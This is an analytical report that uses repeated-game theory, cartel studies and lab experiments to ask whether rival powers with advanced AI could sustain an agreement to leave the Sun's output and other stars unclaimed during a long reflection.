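# Temptation and feasible punishment in restraint over cosmic resources

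## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

In a restraint agreement over cosmic resources, several powers agree to leave the resources of space, from the Sun's output to other stars, unclaimed for a time. The idea comes from philosophers who think humanity should work out what it values before it settles the stars. No agreement exists on that scale. The closest is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which leaves it unclear how far private parties may use the resources they find in space. Whether a restraint agreement could last is a question for the theory of repeated games, which studies parties who interact again and again. According to this theory, an agreement holds only if a party gains no more by breaking it than the others can afterwards make it lose.

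In the case considered here, two or more powers have advanced AI that lets them build self-replicating industry in space. They have agreed to leave the Sun's output and the stars alone while humanity deliberates, and there is no world government above them. Any of them could launch first and seize resources unilaterally, which this report calls a grab. It could keep whatever it took, because resources in space are much easier to hold than to take from their holder. The other powers can't undo a grab by force, but they can refuse all further dealings with the power that made it. The question is whether the prospect of losing their cooperation would stop a power from launching.

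*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how a grab might go using Dyson swarms (very large numbers of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun). The collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors, so growth compounds. On the post's figures, four years of this would multiply the first mover's collecting area about 80 times, and a rival who noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. These figures come from one author's rough modelling, and the post warns that competition of this kind is hard to predict. A commenter objected that the gap would never open, since no power with the technology would wait a year while another grew. That is a fair point about a race, but under a restraint agreement everyone has promised to hold back, which gives a party that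 breaks the agreement the chance to open that gap.

The stars would follow cheaply. By the estimate in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

### The long reflection

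The best-known reason for leaving cosmic resources untouched is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord set out in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of its own destruction is low and stays low. It then takes its time to reflect on which futures are worth having, and only then sets about achieving its potential. The reflection is meant to make humanity reasonably sure of the future it wants before it does anything irreversible, and settling other star systems is the standard example of an irreversible step. The philosopher William MacAskill has also argued for a long reflection, on the ground that every past society confidently held some monstrous moral view and ours probably does too.

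The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects proposed lengths for the reflection, from centuries to millions of years. More recent proposals are shorter. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* notes that Ord never meant the idea as an exact plan, and argues that humans assisted by AI might get further in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand.

However long the wait lasts, it requires restraint from everyone able to expand, because humanity can only decide how to use resources that nobody has already taken. If nine powers deliberate and a tenth launches probes, the tenth power's values determine what happens wherever those probes arrive, however good the other nine's arguments are. This sets the long reflection apart from most collective projects, where a few absentees do limited damage. *Space governance*, a research profile from the careers advice charity 80,000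 Hours, argues that independent rushes to settle space would make agreement on a period of reflection far harder to reach, and that self-replicating probes might be difficult to reverse once launched. It also warns that serious delay sometimes requires an infeasible amount of multilateral agreement.

Some people think the idea is unwise. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that preventing practically irreversible change for centuries would take coordination strong and intrusive enough to count as world government. He adds that people would grow used to a static world, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group with a veto could keep it going forever.

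A restraint agreement is much narrower than the regime Hanson attacks, since it forbids claims in space but leaves life on Earth free to change. Ord does not want a world government either. Writing about existential security, he guesses that a bare minimum of internationally binding constraints would work better. So the test can inform a real disagreement about whether even a narrow agreement can survive with nobody above the parties to enforce it.

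### Repeated games in one table

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose powers A and B each choose, once per period, whether to keep the agreement or grab resources. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the agreement | B grabs |
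|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by keeping it. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by keeping it. If the game is played only once, A therefore does better by grabbing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both break the agreement and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

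Repetition changes this, because A now has to consider what B will do in every later period. How much those periods matter to A depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a power gives to a payoff one period later. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after that. A patient power has a δ near 1. In the test, δ is given, like the payoffs.

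Suppose B follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone cheats and then stopping for good. With δ at 0.9, keeping the agreement gives A 3 in every period, which is worth 30 in all. Grabbing gives A 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 14, so A keeps the agreement. With δ at 0.3, keeping is worth about 4.3 and grabbing about 5.4, so A grabs. The two options are worth the same when δ is 0.5.

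In that sum, the 3 is the cooperative payoff (c), which a power gets each period while all keep the agreement. The 1 is the punishment payoff (v), which it gets each period, apart from any loot, once the others respond to its breach. The difference between them, here 2, is the punishment loss (L). The extra 2 that A gets in the period of the breach is its one-time gain (G). The test's central constraint is the general form of this comparison.

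A threat also has to be worth carrying out when the time comes. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if no party would want to depart from its own strategy at any point in the game, including after somebody has cheated. The threat in the table passes this test, because once A has started grabbing every period, B gets 1 by grabbing too and 0 by holding back. A threat to start a ruinous war over a seized asteroid would probably fail this test, because the punisher has already lost the asteroid and would lose much more by fighting. A power that sees this will ignore the threat, so the threat can't sustain an agreement.

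The harshest possible punishment holds a power to its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. To find A's minmax payoff, suppose B picks a column and A then picks its best row. If B keeps the agreement, A can get 5, and if B grabs, A can still get 1. So the worst B can do to A is 1. B can't hold A to the 0 in the table, because A would switch rows and get 1. In this game the trigger strategy already pushes A down to its minmax payoff, but in general a punishment may leave a power well above it.

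According to a folk theorem, if the parties are patient enough, threats of punishment can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. The name comes from the 1950s, when game theorists all knew the result before anyone had published it. Versions for different kinds of game have their own technical conditions, but they share two limits that matter for space.

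A folk theorem shows that an outcome can hold without predicting that it will. In the table, both powers grabbing in every period is just as stable as both keeping the agreement, and patience doesn't rule it out.

The other concerns endings. If A and B both know which round is the last, neither has anything left to lose in it, so both grab. But then neither has anything to lose in the round before, and the agreement unravels back to the start. A long reflection with an announced end date looks vulnerable to this unless the powers expect to go on trading and working together afterwards. If they do, a power that cheats in the last year of waiting still has that cooperation to lose.

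### Why space is a hard case

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) takes an optimistic view, suggesting that many agreements to slow down explosive growth could work as repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In its example, the United States pledges to limit how much new electricity generating capacity it builds each year and keeps the pledge, China does the same, and the two settle into stable cooperation. The table fits this example well, since a country that overbuilds for a year gets a head start, and then the other country builds as well. The table fits much less well for agreements not to seize unclaimed space resources, which the same passage also counts among the promising ones.

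The problem is defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding resources is much easier than taking them from their holder. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, it lets even a fairly weak party keep its territory against stronger attackers. Past periods of defence dominance were temporary, with castles and trenches favouring the defender only until attackers found ways to overcome them. Star systems might be different. If they strongly favour the defender, whoever holds them at the start could in principle hold them indefinitely. This is a conjecture about technology nobody has built, and there is evidence on both sides, but the case being tested here assumes it.

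Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names a strong defensive advantage (defence dominance) as one of three conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressures from shaping history, alongside a world government and strong multilateral coordination. That makes sense for resources that somebody already holds, because nobody gains by attacking. But a stronger defensive advantage also makes it more valuable to be the first to reach resources that nobody holds yet.

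It also determines what kind of punishment is possible. Forethought hopes that clear international law would make other countries more likely to step in against a grab while they still could. If they are too late, or could never have stopped it, the only punishment left is withheld cooperation, which doesn't require force. They can end trade, joint projects and the exchange of knowledge, and refuse to recognise the cheat's claims.

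The table's arithmetic no longer holds when the two are combined. In the table, a cheat gets 5 once and then drops to 1. But a power that has seized a share of the Sun's output, and can defend it, keeps that share in every later period, whether or not it is punished. Withholding cooperation can at most reduce a power to autarky, meaning life on its own resources with no exchange with others, and the seizure has just made those resources much larger. Forethought estimates the possible gain in energy at roughly a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

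Subgame perfection also gets harder to satisfy, because powers that withhold exchange give up their own gains from it, and those gains are large when the partner has that much energy. The powers may not even feel much injured, since, as Forethought points out, a first mover could dominate the others without ever making them worse off in absolute terms.

The agreement might still hold. The others might have something to offer that no amount of sunlight can replace, and a patient power would care about losing it far into the future. But a patient power would also care about how long it could keep what it seized, so the folk theorem alone can't establish whether the agreement would hold. That requires comparing what this power would gain by seizing the resources with what it would lose.

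### The steps of the test

1. Write down the constraint for the simplest case, a one-time gain, with the gain from a breach on one side and the discounted punishment loss on the other.
2. Estimate how much a single grab could take before the others respond. This depends on the response lag (k), the number of periods between a breach and the start of punishment.
3. Check whether the gain lasts. If the power keeps its loot, replace the one-time gain with a lasting gain (g), the extra payoff that the loot yields in every later period.
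4. Find the worst the other powers could do, by force or without it, to a cheat that responds as well as it can. That is its minmax payoff.
5. Put a value on the cooperation that the others could withhold, and ask whether they would really go on withholding it at a cost to themselves.
6. Run the whole comparison with numbers, and see which of them the result depends on.
7. If the agreement fails, change its terms so that a breach gains less or costs more, and run the test again.

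## Writing down the test for a one-time gain

In the simplest version of the test, a power that breaks the agreement collects an extra payoff G in that period and gains nothing more from what it grabbed. The others notice at once and respond from the next period on. Both assumptions make the agreement easier to sustain, because a grab is harder to deter if its gains last or if it runs for several periods before anybody reacts.

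A power that keeps the agreement gets c in this period and in every later one. Each payment counts for δ times the one before, so the whole stream is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1−δ)

With c at 3 and δ at 0.9, this gives the 30 found earlier. A power that cheats gets c + G now and v in every later period. The stream of v's starts one period late, so cheating is worth

c + G + δv/(1−δ)

The power keeps the agreement if c/(1−δ) is at least as large as this. Subtracting c from both sides leaves δc/(1−δ) on the left, and moving the v term across turns c into c − v, which is the punishment loss L. The condition is then

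G ≤ δL/(1−δ)

On the left is what the breach gains. On the right is everything the others can afterwards make the cheat lose, valued at the moment of the breach. Solving for δ gives the lowest discount factor that is enough:

δ ≥ G/(G+L)

With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 for keeping the agreement, 5 for cheating, 1 under punishment), G and L are both 2, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, the same value at which the two options were equal before.

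If a power can't gain by cheating now, it can't gain by waiting ten years to cheat, because every period under the agreement looks like the one before.

### How patient is patient enough

The factor δ/(1−δ) is the present value of receiving 1 in every period, starting with the next. If a power discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so that δ is 1/(1+r), the factor is 1/r and the constraint becomes G ≤ L/r. At 2% a year, the threat of losing L every year deters a power from taking any one-time gain up to 50 times L.

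The discount factor must also include the chance that cooperation ends for an unrelated reason. A power might care about the year 3000 as much as today and still have a δ of 0.99, because it thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a war or a change of regime will end the relationship. The table shows how large a gain such a power would pass up.

| Chance per period that cooperation ends anyway | δ | Largest gain the threat deters |
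|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 × L |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 9 × L |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 99 × L |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 999 × L |
| 1 in a million | 0.999999 | 999,999 × L |

Now suppose G is a billion times L. The threshold is 1,000,000,000/1,000,000,001, which is about one billionth below 1. A power with that δ gives a payoff a billion periods away more than a third of the weight of a payoff today. If a period is a year, the power has to care about its trade relations a billion years from now and be almost certain that it would still have them if it behaved.

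Dropping discounting doesn't help much. A perfectly patient power punished for T periods loses T times L, so the others would have to punish it for a billion periods just to cancel the gain.

The figure of a billion matches Forethought's estimate of how much more energy the Sun offers than the sunlight falling on Earth. But G and L measure what the power cares about, which may not be energy. If its payoff rises in proportion to energy, and it loses about as much from a year of punishment as it would gain from a year of Earth's sunlight, a billion is the right order of magnitude. If each doubling of energy is worth the same to it, a billionfold increase is only about 30 doublings, and the threshold might be quite ordinary. Anyone running the test needs to settle how the power values energy before putting in numbers, because the answer can change the ratio by a factor of tens of millions.

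### Which punishment to put in

The constraint takes v as given, but v depends on what the others would do to a cheat. Three results in the theory of repeated games show how low a credible punishment can push v.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the easiest threat to believe, which is to play an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In such an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both powers grab. The parties follow a trigger strategy with this equilibrium as the punishment. According to the theorem as Manea (2016) states it in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, this can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every party more than the one-shot equilibrium does, provided δ is high enough. Each party is willing to carry out the punishment because doing so is already its best response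 to the others' moves. However, the punishment is only as harsh as the one-shot equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that patient parties can often push a cheat's payoff lower, down to its minmax payoff. This result isn't needed for the prisoner's dilemma, but in games where it is needed, the punishment may hurt the punishers too.

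This causes serious trouble in one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, where the punisher loses 2 in every period of punishment and the cheat gets 0. The punisher will keep going only if it faces a longer punishment for stopping. Whoever would carry out that punishment must face a still longer one, and so on. The punishments can keep getting longer if there is no discounting, but with discounting the threats stop working, because adding distant periods to a punishment makes it hardly any worse.

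In their solution for two players, both minmax each other for a set number of periods and then go back to cooperating. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts over. The punisher accepts the loss because finishing the punishment is the quickest way back to cooperation.

With three or more players, there may be no set of moves that minmaxes all of them at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the others minmax the cheat for long enough to wipe out its gain, then give each punisher a small permanent bonus. This works only if the parties can raise the punishers' payoffs without also raising the cheat's. They can do this if the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, which is called the full-dimensionality condition.

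In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. The minmax payoff is 0, yet no credible arrangement gives them less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are, because a player who punishes another suffers the same loss. Later work by Abreu, Dutta and Smith, which Manea summarises, requires only that no two players have equivalent payoff functions. Rival powers that each want resources for themselves should meet that condition easily. Two powers that wanted exactly the same future for the stars would not meet it, but they would also have little reason to object if the other seized resources.

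These theorems show that a schedule of punishments and bonuses exists, but it is less certain that the others would stick to it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that parties who can talk after a breach may call off a punishment that hurts them.

The most useful result for writing the test is in Abreu's (1988) *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*. Abreu took the discount factor δ as given, whereas the folk theorems let it rise as high as they need. He showed that each player has a worst credible punishment, and that threatening it after every breach, large or small, sustains anything that a more elaborate set of threats could sustain. With discounting, there is therefore no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". If a cheat refuses to go along with the punishment, the other players can restart the punishment.

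So the test needs one v for each power, taken from the worst credible punishment for that power. (If payoffs vary during the punishment, v is the constant payoff that would be worth the same.) If the agreement fails with that v, graduated sanctions can't sustain it either. The worst credible punishment may be hard to work out, but it can never push a power below its minmax payoff, which gives a quick check. If the agreement fails even with the minmax payoff as v, no credible punishment can sustain it.

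Harsher punishment helps only in proportion to how much it raises L, though. If the others could push v from 1 down to −1 in the example, L would double from 2 to 4 and the threshold would fall from 0.5 to a third. If the gain were a billion times the original L, the power would still have to look half a billion periods ahead, rather than a billion, after the same doubling.

### Patience first, or the prize first

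People sometimes say that restraint over cosmic resources should be feasible because advanced civilisations will be very patient. The folk theorems seem to support this. If G and L are fixed, the right-hand side of the constraint grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so for any one-time gain, some degree of patience is enough.

But if δ is fixed instead, the right-hand side is a fixed number, and any gain above it defeats the agreement. A folk theorem takes the payoffs as given and applies when the players are patient enough. In a restraint agreement, the powers' patience is already given, and technology determines the size of the prize. Each time the prize grows tenfold, a power has to look about ten times as far ahead for the agreement to hold. Whether a power is patient enough therefore depends on how large the gain is compared with the loss.

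Falling just short of the threshold can be as bad as falling far short. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is also one half. For any δ below that, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. At one half, there are many other equilibria, including full cooperation.

### When the prize is unusually large

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied cartels in which the profit at stake changes from one period to the next. Several firms keep prices high by tacit agreement while demand goes up and down at random. Every firm sees current demand before setting its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market for one period, but from then on competition drives all the firms' profits to zero.

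The gain from cheating depends on today's demand. The punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average future demand, and a boom today doesn't change that. So a large enough boom makes cheating worthwhile even if it wasn't the year before.

In an invented example, three firms each earn 10 in a normal period. A firm that undercuts the other two takes their profits, gaining 20, but loses 50 in future cartel profits, so the cartel holds. Then a boom raises each firm's profit to 30. Undercutting now gains 60, so the cartel breaks unless the firms cut their prices until each earns only 25, which limits the gain to 50. This is why Rotemberg and Saloner expect cartel prices to fall in booms. If the firms must either collude fully or compete, Rotemberg and Saloner expect a price war.

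A restraint agreement faces the same problem on a larger scale. Once self-replicating industry makes other stars reachable, G jumps, while the trade and joint projects that the others could withhold may be worth no more than they were the year before. Decades of kept agreements on smaller matters are weak evidence that this one will hold, because the earlier gains may simply have been too small to make breaking those agreements worthwhile.

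The evidence from real markets is mixed. In the 1984 working version of their paper, Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to three industries. American cement prices between 1947 and 1981 tended to fall, relative to other prices, when the economy grew faster. Car makers seem to have colluded in 1954 and 1956 but competed in 1955, a boom year in which production rose by 45%. An American railroad cartel had its worst price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years when the railroads carried the most grain.

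*Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison 1994) re-examined the railroad cartel and found some support for a rival theory by Green and Porter. In that theory, firms see the market price but not their rivals' output, so they can't tell an unexpected slump in demand from cheating, and the slump sets off a price war. A wider study of manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, but it found that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, which fits Rotemberg and Saloner.

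*Collusion over the Business Cycle* showed theoretically that the prediction depends on what a boom implies about future growth. If fast growth tends to be followed by more fast growth, a boom also raises the future profits that a cheat would lose, and the best collusive price may rise. The original result is therefore most reliable when the prize is large now and the value of future cooperation hasn't grown with it.

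Laboratory results fit the theory better. Rojas (2012), in *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion*, found that collusion dropped sharply when players knew that unusually high demand was coming, and returned to high levels otherwise. An earlier version, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, gives the payoffs. In high-demand rounds, a cheat got 43 and a cooperator got 26, so cheating gained 17. Rojas calculated the loss from permanent punishment as 15.96, using a δ of 0.75, so cheating should have been profitable only in those rounds. Cooperation did drop in all six of them. With a second set of payoffs, where cheating in high demand gained 12 and punishment meant a loss of 21.90, cooperation dropped less or not at all.

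However, players knew that the first 30 rounds would take place, and only the rounds after that were uncertain. With 20 certain rounds still to come, permanent punishment would have lost a cheater over 100, far more than the 17 on offer, yet some players cheated anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large immediate prize tempts people, but much weaker evidence of exactly where the threshold lies.

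### What people do when the constraint holds

Experiments on the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma test the threshold more directly. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed these experiments and pooled their data in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The 2016 working version covers 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

The designs are similar. Two people play the same game repeatedly, seeing each other's moves. After every round, the game continues with a known, fixed probability, which serves as δ. When a game ends, each player starts another, usually with a new partner, so people can learn from experience.

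Repeated play increases cooperation, but the effect is larger once people have had practice. In the 1970s Roth and Murnighan had each participant play only one repeated game per condition, against a programmed opponent. Raising the chance of continuation from 0.105 to 0.895 raised cooperation in the first round only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the rise would be from about 20% to 81% for players on their fifteenth game with the same payoffs. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó added games of known length as a control and found that the prospect of future play reduced opportunism much as theory predicts.

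People also seem to make the threats that the theory relies on. In most experiments where researchers estimated or elicited players' strategies, most players used one of three simple ones: always defect, defect for good after one betrayal, or tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move.

In the pooled data, 14% of players cooperated in the opening round of their seventh game in experiments where the constraint failed, compared with 49% where it held. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that meeting the constraint is a necessary condition for cooperation among experienced players.

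Satisfying the constraint is far from sufficient for cooperation. Even where it held, about half of the players defected in the first round. Among the designs with a δ of 0.75 or more, all of which satisfied the constraint, first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 0% to 87%.

Much of the explanation is a payoff that the constraint leaves out. The constraint assumes that the other party will keep the agreement as long as you do. A real player can't be sure of that, and has to worry about being the only one who held back. In the table from the previous section, that player gets 0 when it could have had 1 by grabbing too. This difference, which we can call s, doesn't appear in G ≤ δL/(1−δ).

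Dal Bó and Fréchette bring it in by asking whether cooperation would still be the better choice for someone who thought the other player equally likely to cooperate until betrayed or to defect from the start. In this report's symbols, that requires

δ ≥ (G+s)/(G+s+L)

When G and L are 2 and s is 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If δ is between those two values, the agreement passes the standard test but is still fragile. At a δ of 0.55, a power should hold back only if it is at least 69% confident that the other will too. At a δ of 0.9, 6% confidence is enough.

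In the pooled data, 56% of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when the stricter condition held, compared with 16% when it failed. When only the basic constraint held, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played once. Cooperation was common only when δ was well above the stricter threshold, so a restraint agreement that barely passes the test should be considered likely to fail.

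Having more parties makes this worse. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) extends the same kind of calculation to games with more than two players. Suppose ten powers have an agreement, and a launch by any one ruins it for the rest. A power that is 95% sure that each of the other nine will keep to it, and treats their choices as independent, is only 63% sure that all nine will. In the example, that wouldn't be enough at a δ of 0.55.

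Powers deciding whether to hold back from taking cosmic resources would also be beginners. In their first game, 34% of laboratory players cooperated where the constraint failed and 51% where it held, a much smaller gap than experienced players showed. Inexperience could help restraint as well as hurt it, since beginners sometimes cooperate when theory predicts they won't. Governments have long experience of dealing with one another, unlike students meeting anonymously in a laboratory, but they will have no practice at this game.

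The ratio of gain to loss, which sets the threshold in the test, was also small in these experiments. In the repeated games that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, G was never more than 2.57 times L, so the highest threshold was about 0.72. To study a gain even a thousand times the loss, an experimenter would need games that last a thousand rounds on average.

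## Estimating how much one grab could take

A power that seized resources in space could gain vastly more than anyone who cheats in a laboratory game. It helps to measure those resources first in physical quantities, such as watts and galaxies, and then ask what they are worth to anyone. The physical totals are an upper limit on the gain, because a power can take only what it reaches before the others react, and it might have received some of that under the agreement anyway.

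### The Sun

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 2 × 10¹⁷ fall on Earth (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). The Sun's total output is therefore about two billion times what Earth receives. The previous section's figure of a billion is a rougher version of the same estimate, and a factor of two hardly matters here.

The choice of baseline matters more. Ord puts humanity's current energy use at about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is about 33 trillion times that. If ten powers shared Earth's sunlight equally, the Sun's total output would be 20 billion times each one's share. The baseline for the test should be what a power would have while keeping the agreement. For a power that has promised to stay on Earth, that is roughly its share of Earth's sunlight, or less.

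MacAskill's essay for Forethought explains that so much energy would matter politically because a country or company that grabbed unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. It could outgrow and dominate its rivals without military action. They might develop the same machines a few years later and find little left to use them on.

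### Beyond the solar system

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away for anything launched today to reach, even at the speed of light. Using the standard model of cosmology, Ord calculates that the limit of what we can reach is now 16.5 billion light years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. The table uses his figures for starlight. The times in the last two rows assume travel close to the speed of light.

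| What a power might take | Starlight (watts) | Multiple of Earth's sunlight | Time needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion | Decades, to build the collectors |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ | About 100,000 years |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 30 billion years for the first half |

The last column matters because the test discounts later payoffs. A power that discounts the future by only one part in a million each year would still care about most of the Milky Way, but it would give practically no weight to a galaxy it would reach in a billion years. Distant galaxies therefore add to the temptation only if a power is almost perfectly patient. Unfortunately, the folk theorems also rely on powers being patient to keep their promises.

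The number of galaxies within reach also depends on speed. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light a power could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed. The estimates in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) are much lower than the cube rule gives when applied to Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reachable by the cube rule | Galaxies reachable, Armstrong and Sandberg |
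|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | 10 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | 19 billion | 4.13 billion |

Most of the gap at lower speeds comes from how the craft travel. The cube rule assumes that they keep up their speed, for example by stopping on the way to accelerate again. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord also uses an estimate of galaxy density that is about twice as high. But even the lowest figure in the table is over a hundred million galaxies.

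The launches would need little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram self-copying machine with a rocket. Large launchers in the solar system would accelerate the probe, which would use its rocket only to slow down on arrival. Sending two fusion-powered probes towards each of 762 million galaxies would take about six hours of a complete Dyson swarm's energy output. If the probes were ready in advance, the other powers would have almost no time to respond between the first launch and the last.

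That result depends heavily on the 30-gram payload. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne machine, which they treat as a reasonable upper limit. The same launches would then take 11,400 years of the swarm's output, giving others plenty of time to notice. They think their weakest assumptions concern intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the rockets. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own.

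The cosmology is also somewhat uncertain. Ord notes that if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, doesn't behave as the standard model assumes, there might be no finite limit on the number of galaxies within reach.

### What waiting costs

Each year of delay brings the limit about one light year closer and puts about three galaxies out of reach for good, or about one in five billion of those still reachable. On Ord's figures, a delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of about 50 million years loses 1%. A year's delay also loses roughly the same share of the Sun's remaining light, since nobody can recover the light that escapes and the Sun should go on shining for about another five billion years.

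Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argued that the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives humanity no reason to rush. In a later paper, he added that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved any of several things by one part in five billion, such as the speed of the craft or the quality of what humanity did in each galaxy.

In an online discussion about how humanity might deliberate before settling space, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the value. This is five times Ord's figure, but a thousand years of reflection would still lose only a millionth of the value.

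A power's temptation to break the agreement depends on how much it could add to its own share by not waiting. Even if everyone loses little when everyone waits, it doesn't follow that no power would break the agreement.

Suppose two powers would each get half of the 20 billion galaxies once the waiting ended. Travel time aside, each power loses one and a half galaxies for every year of waiting. If one launches first and claims everything, it gains the other's ten billion. The small loss from delay is a good reason to make the agreement, and it means a power that trusts the other has no need to hurry. But it doesn't reduce how much either power could take from the other's share.

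It also doesn't help a power that fears being second. If both launch together, each still gets about ten billion galaxies, but a power that holds back while the other launches gets none. So the loss from being the only one to hold back (s in the previous section) is as large as the gain from cheating (G). If a power thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or cheat, this roughly doubles how far ahead it has to look for restraint to be worthwhile.

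Armstrong and Sandberg reason similarly about alien civilisations. Each civilisation might be happy to leave the universe empty, but worry that another will seize resources and use them against it. Since launching takes so few resources, each would do better to grab the universe first, even if it only wanted to station probes that kept others out. The argument is weaker for powers in a restraint agreement because, unlike civilisations that have never met, they have cooperation to lose. How much weaker depends on the value of that cooperation.

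Christiano was more hopeful. He guessed that speed would at first matter mainly for claiming nearby stars under a first-come, first-served rule, and he thought the world would probably abandon that rule before settling space. That would remove most of the temptation. In the case considered here, though, nobody could enforce a different rule against a power that had already arrived.

### The first mover's share

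The example with ten billion galaxies assumed that the first mover could claim everything. To do that, it would need a long enough head start, which probably matters most in the solar system.

Jordan Stone, who wrote the forum post on Dyson swarms described in the opening section, divides competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, one actor might gain control of Earth through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one actor might gain control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If neither happens, the competition moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third.

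He gives the third stage so little weight because he thinks anyone who wanted the galaxy should take the Sun first. A power that launched straight for Alpha Centauri would have to use expensive rockets, or lasers without a swarm to power them, and the journey would probably take around a century. A power that built a swarm could later launch faster craft to thousands of stars, and might be able to interfere with the earlier mission on its way. If Stone is right, the others need to deter the building of a swarm, because they will probably have lost their chance by the time the probes start leaving.

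One commenter doubted that the second stage would add much, since economic growth on Earth might already give one country a decisive lead. Such a lead would make a restraint agreement pointless, because no other power could hold that country to it.

A swarm's early growth looks harmless because it uses little material. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, where others turn half of it into collectors. Processing the material and putting the collectors in place takes five years. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury for more mining. On these assumptions, the whole planet is dismantled in about 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

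Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. Ten doublings before the end, the builder has completed more than 80% of the doublings but has only 0.1% of the final collecting area. Stone makes this point too, and says that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. That number doesn't match either obvious baseline. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 4 × 10²³ watts, which is 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 33 billion times what humanity uses now. The 2 million figure is comparable to the 2 billion for the whole Sun, since both are multiples of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

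Stone also modelled a race between two builders. After about 36 years, near the end of construction, the one that started first has about five times as much energy as the other. The cost of catching up rises from 80 times the original investment after four years to about 150 times after five. A large state could afford this, but Stone suspects that it couldn't build and launch the equipment in time.

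Stone's calculations are hard to check. He told commenters that he had replicated Armstrong and Sandberg's model and tried other versions, including some with asteroid mining and faster construction of collectors. He hadn't published this work, partly because it was unfinished and partly because he was unsure whether it was wise to show that swarms are easier to build than people thought.

His growth rates at least look consistent with the published model. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, 55 doublings take about 36 years, including five years to process and place the last collectors, an average of about eight months each. At that rate, a fivefold lead needs a head start of only about a year and a half.

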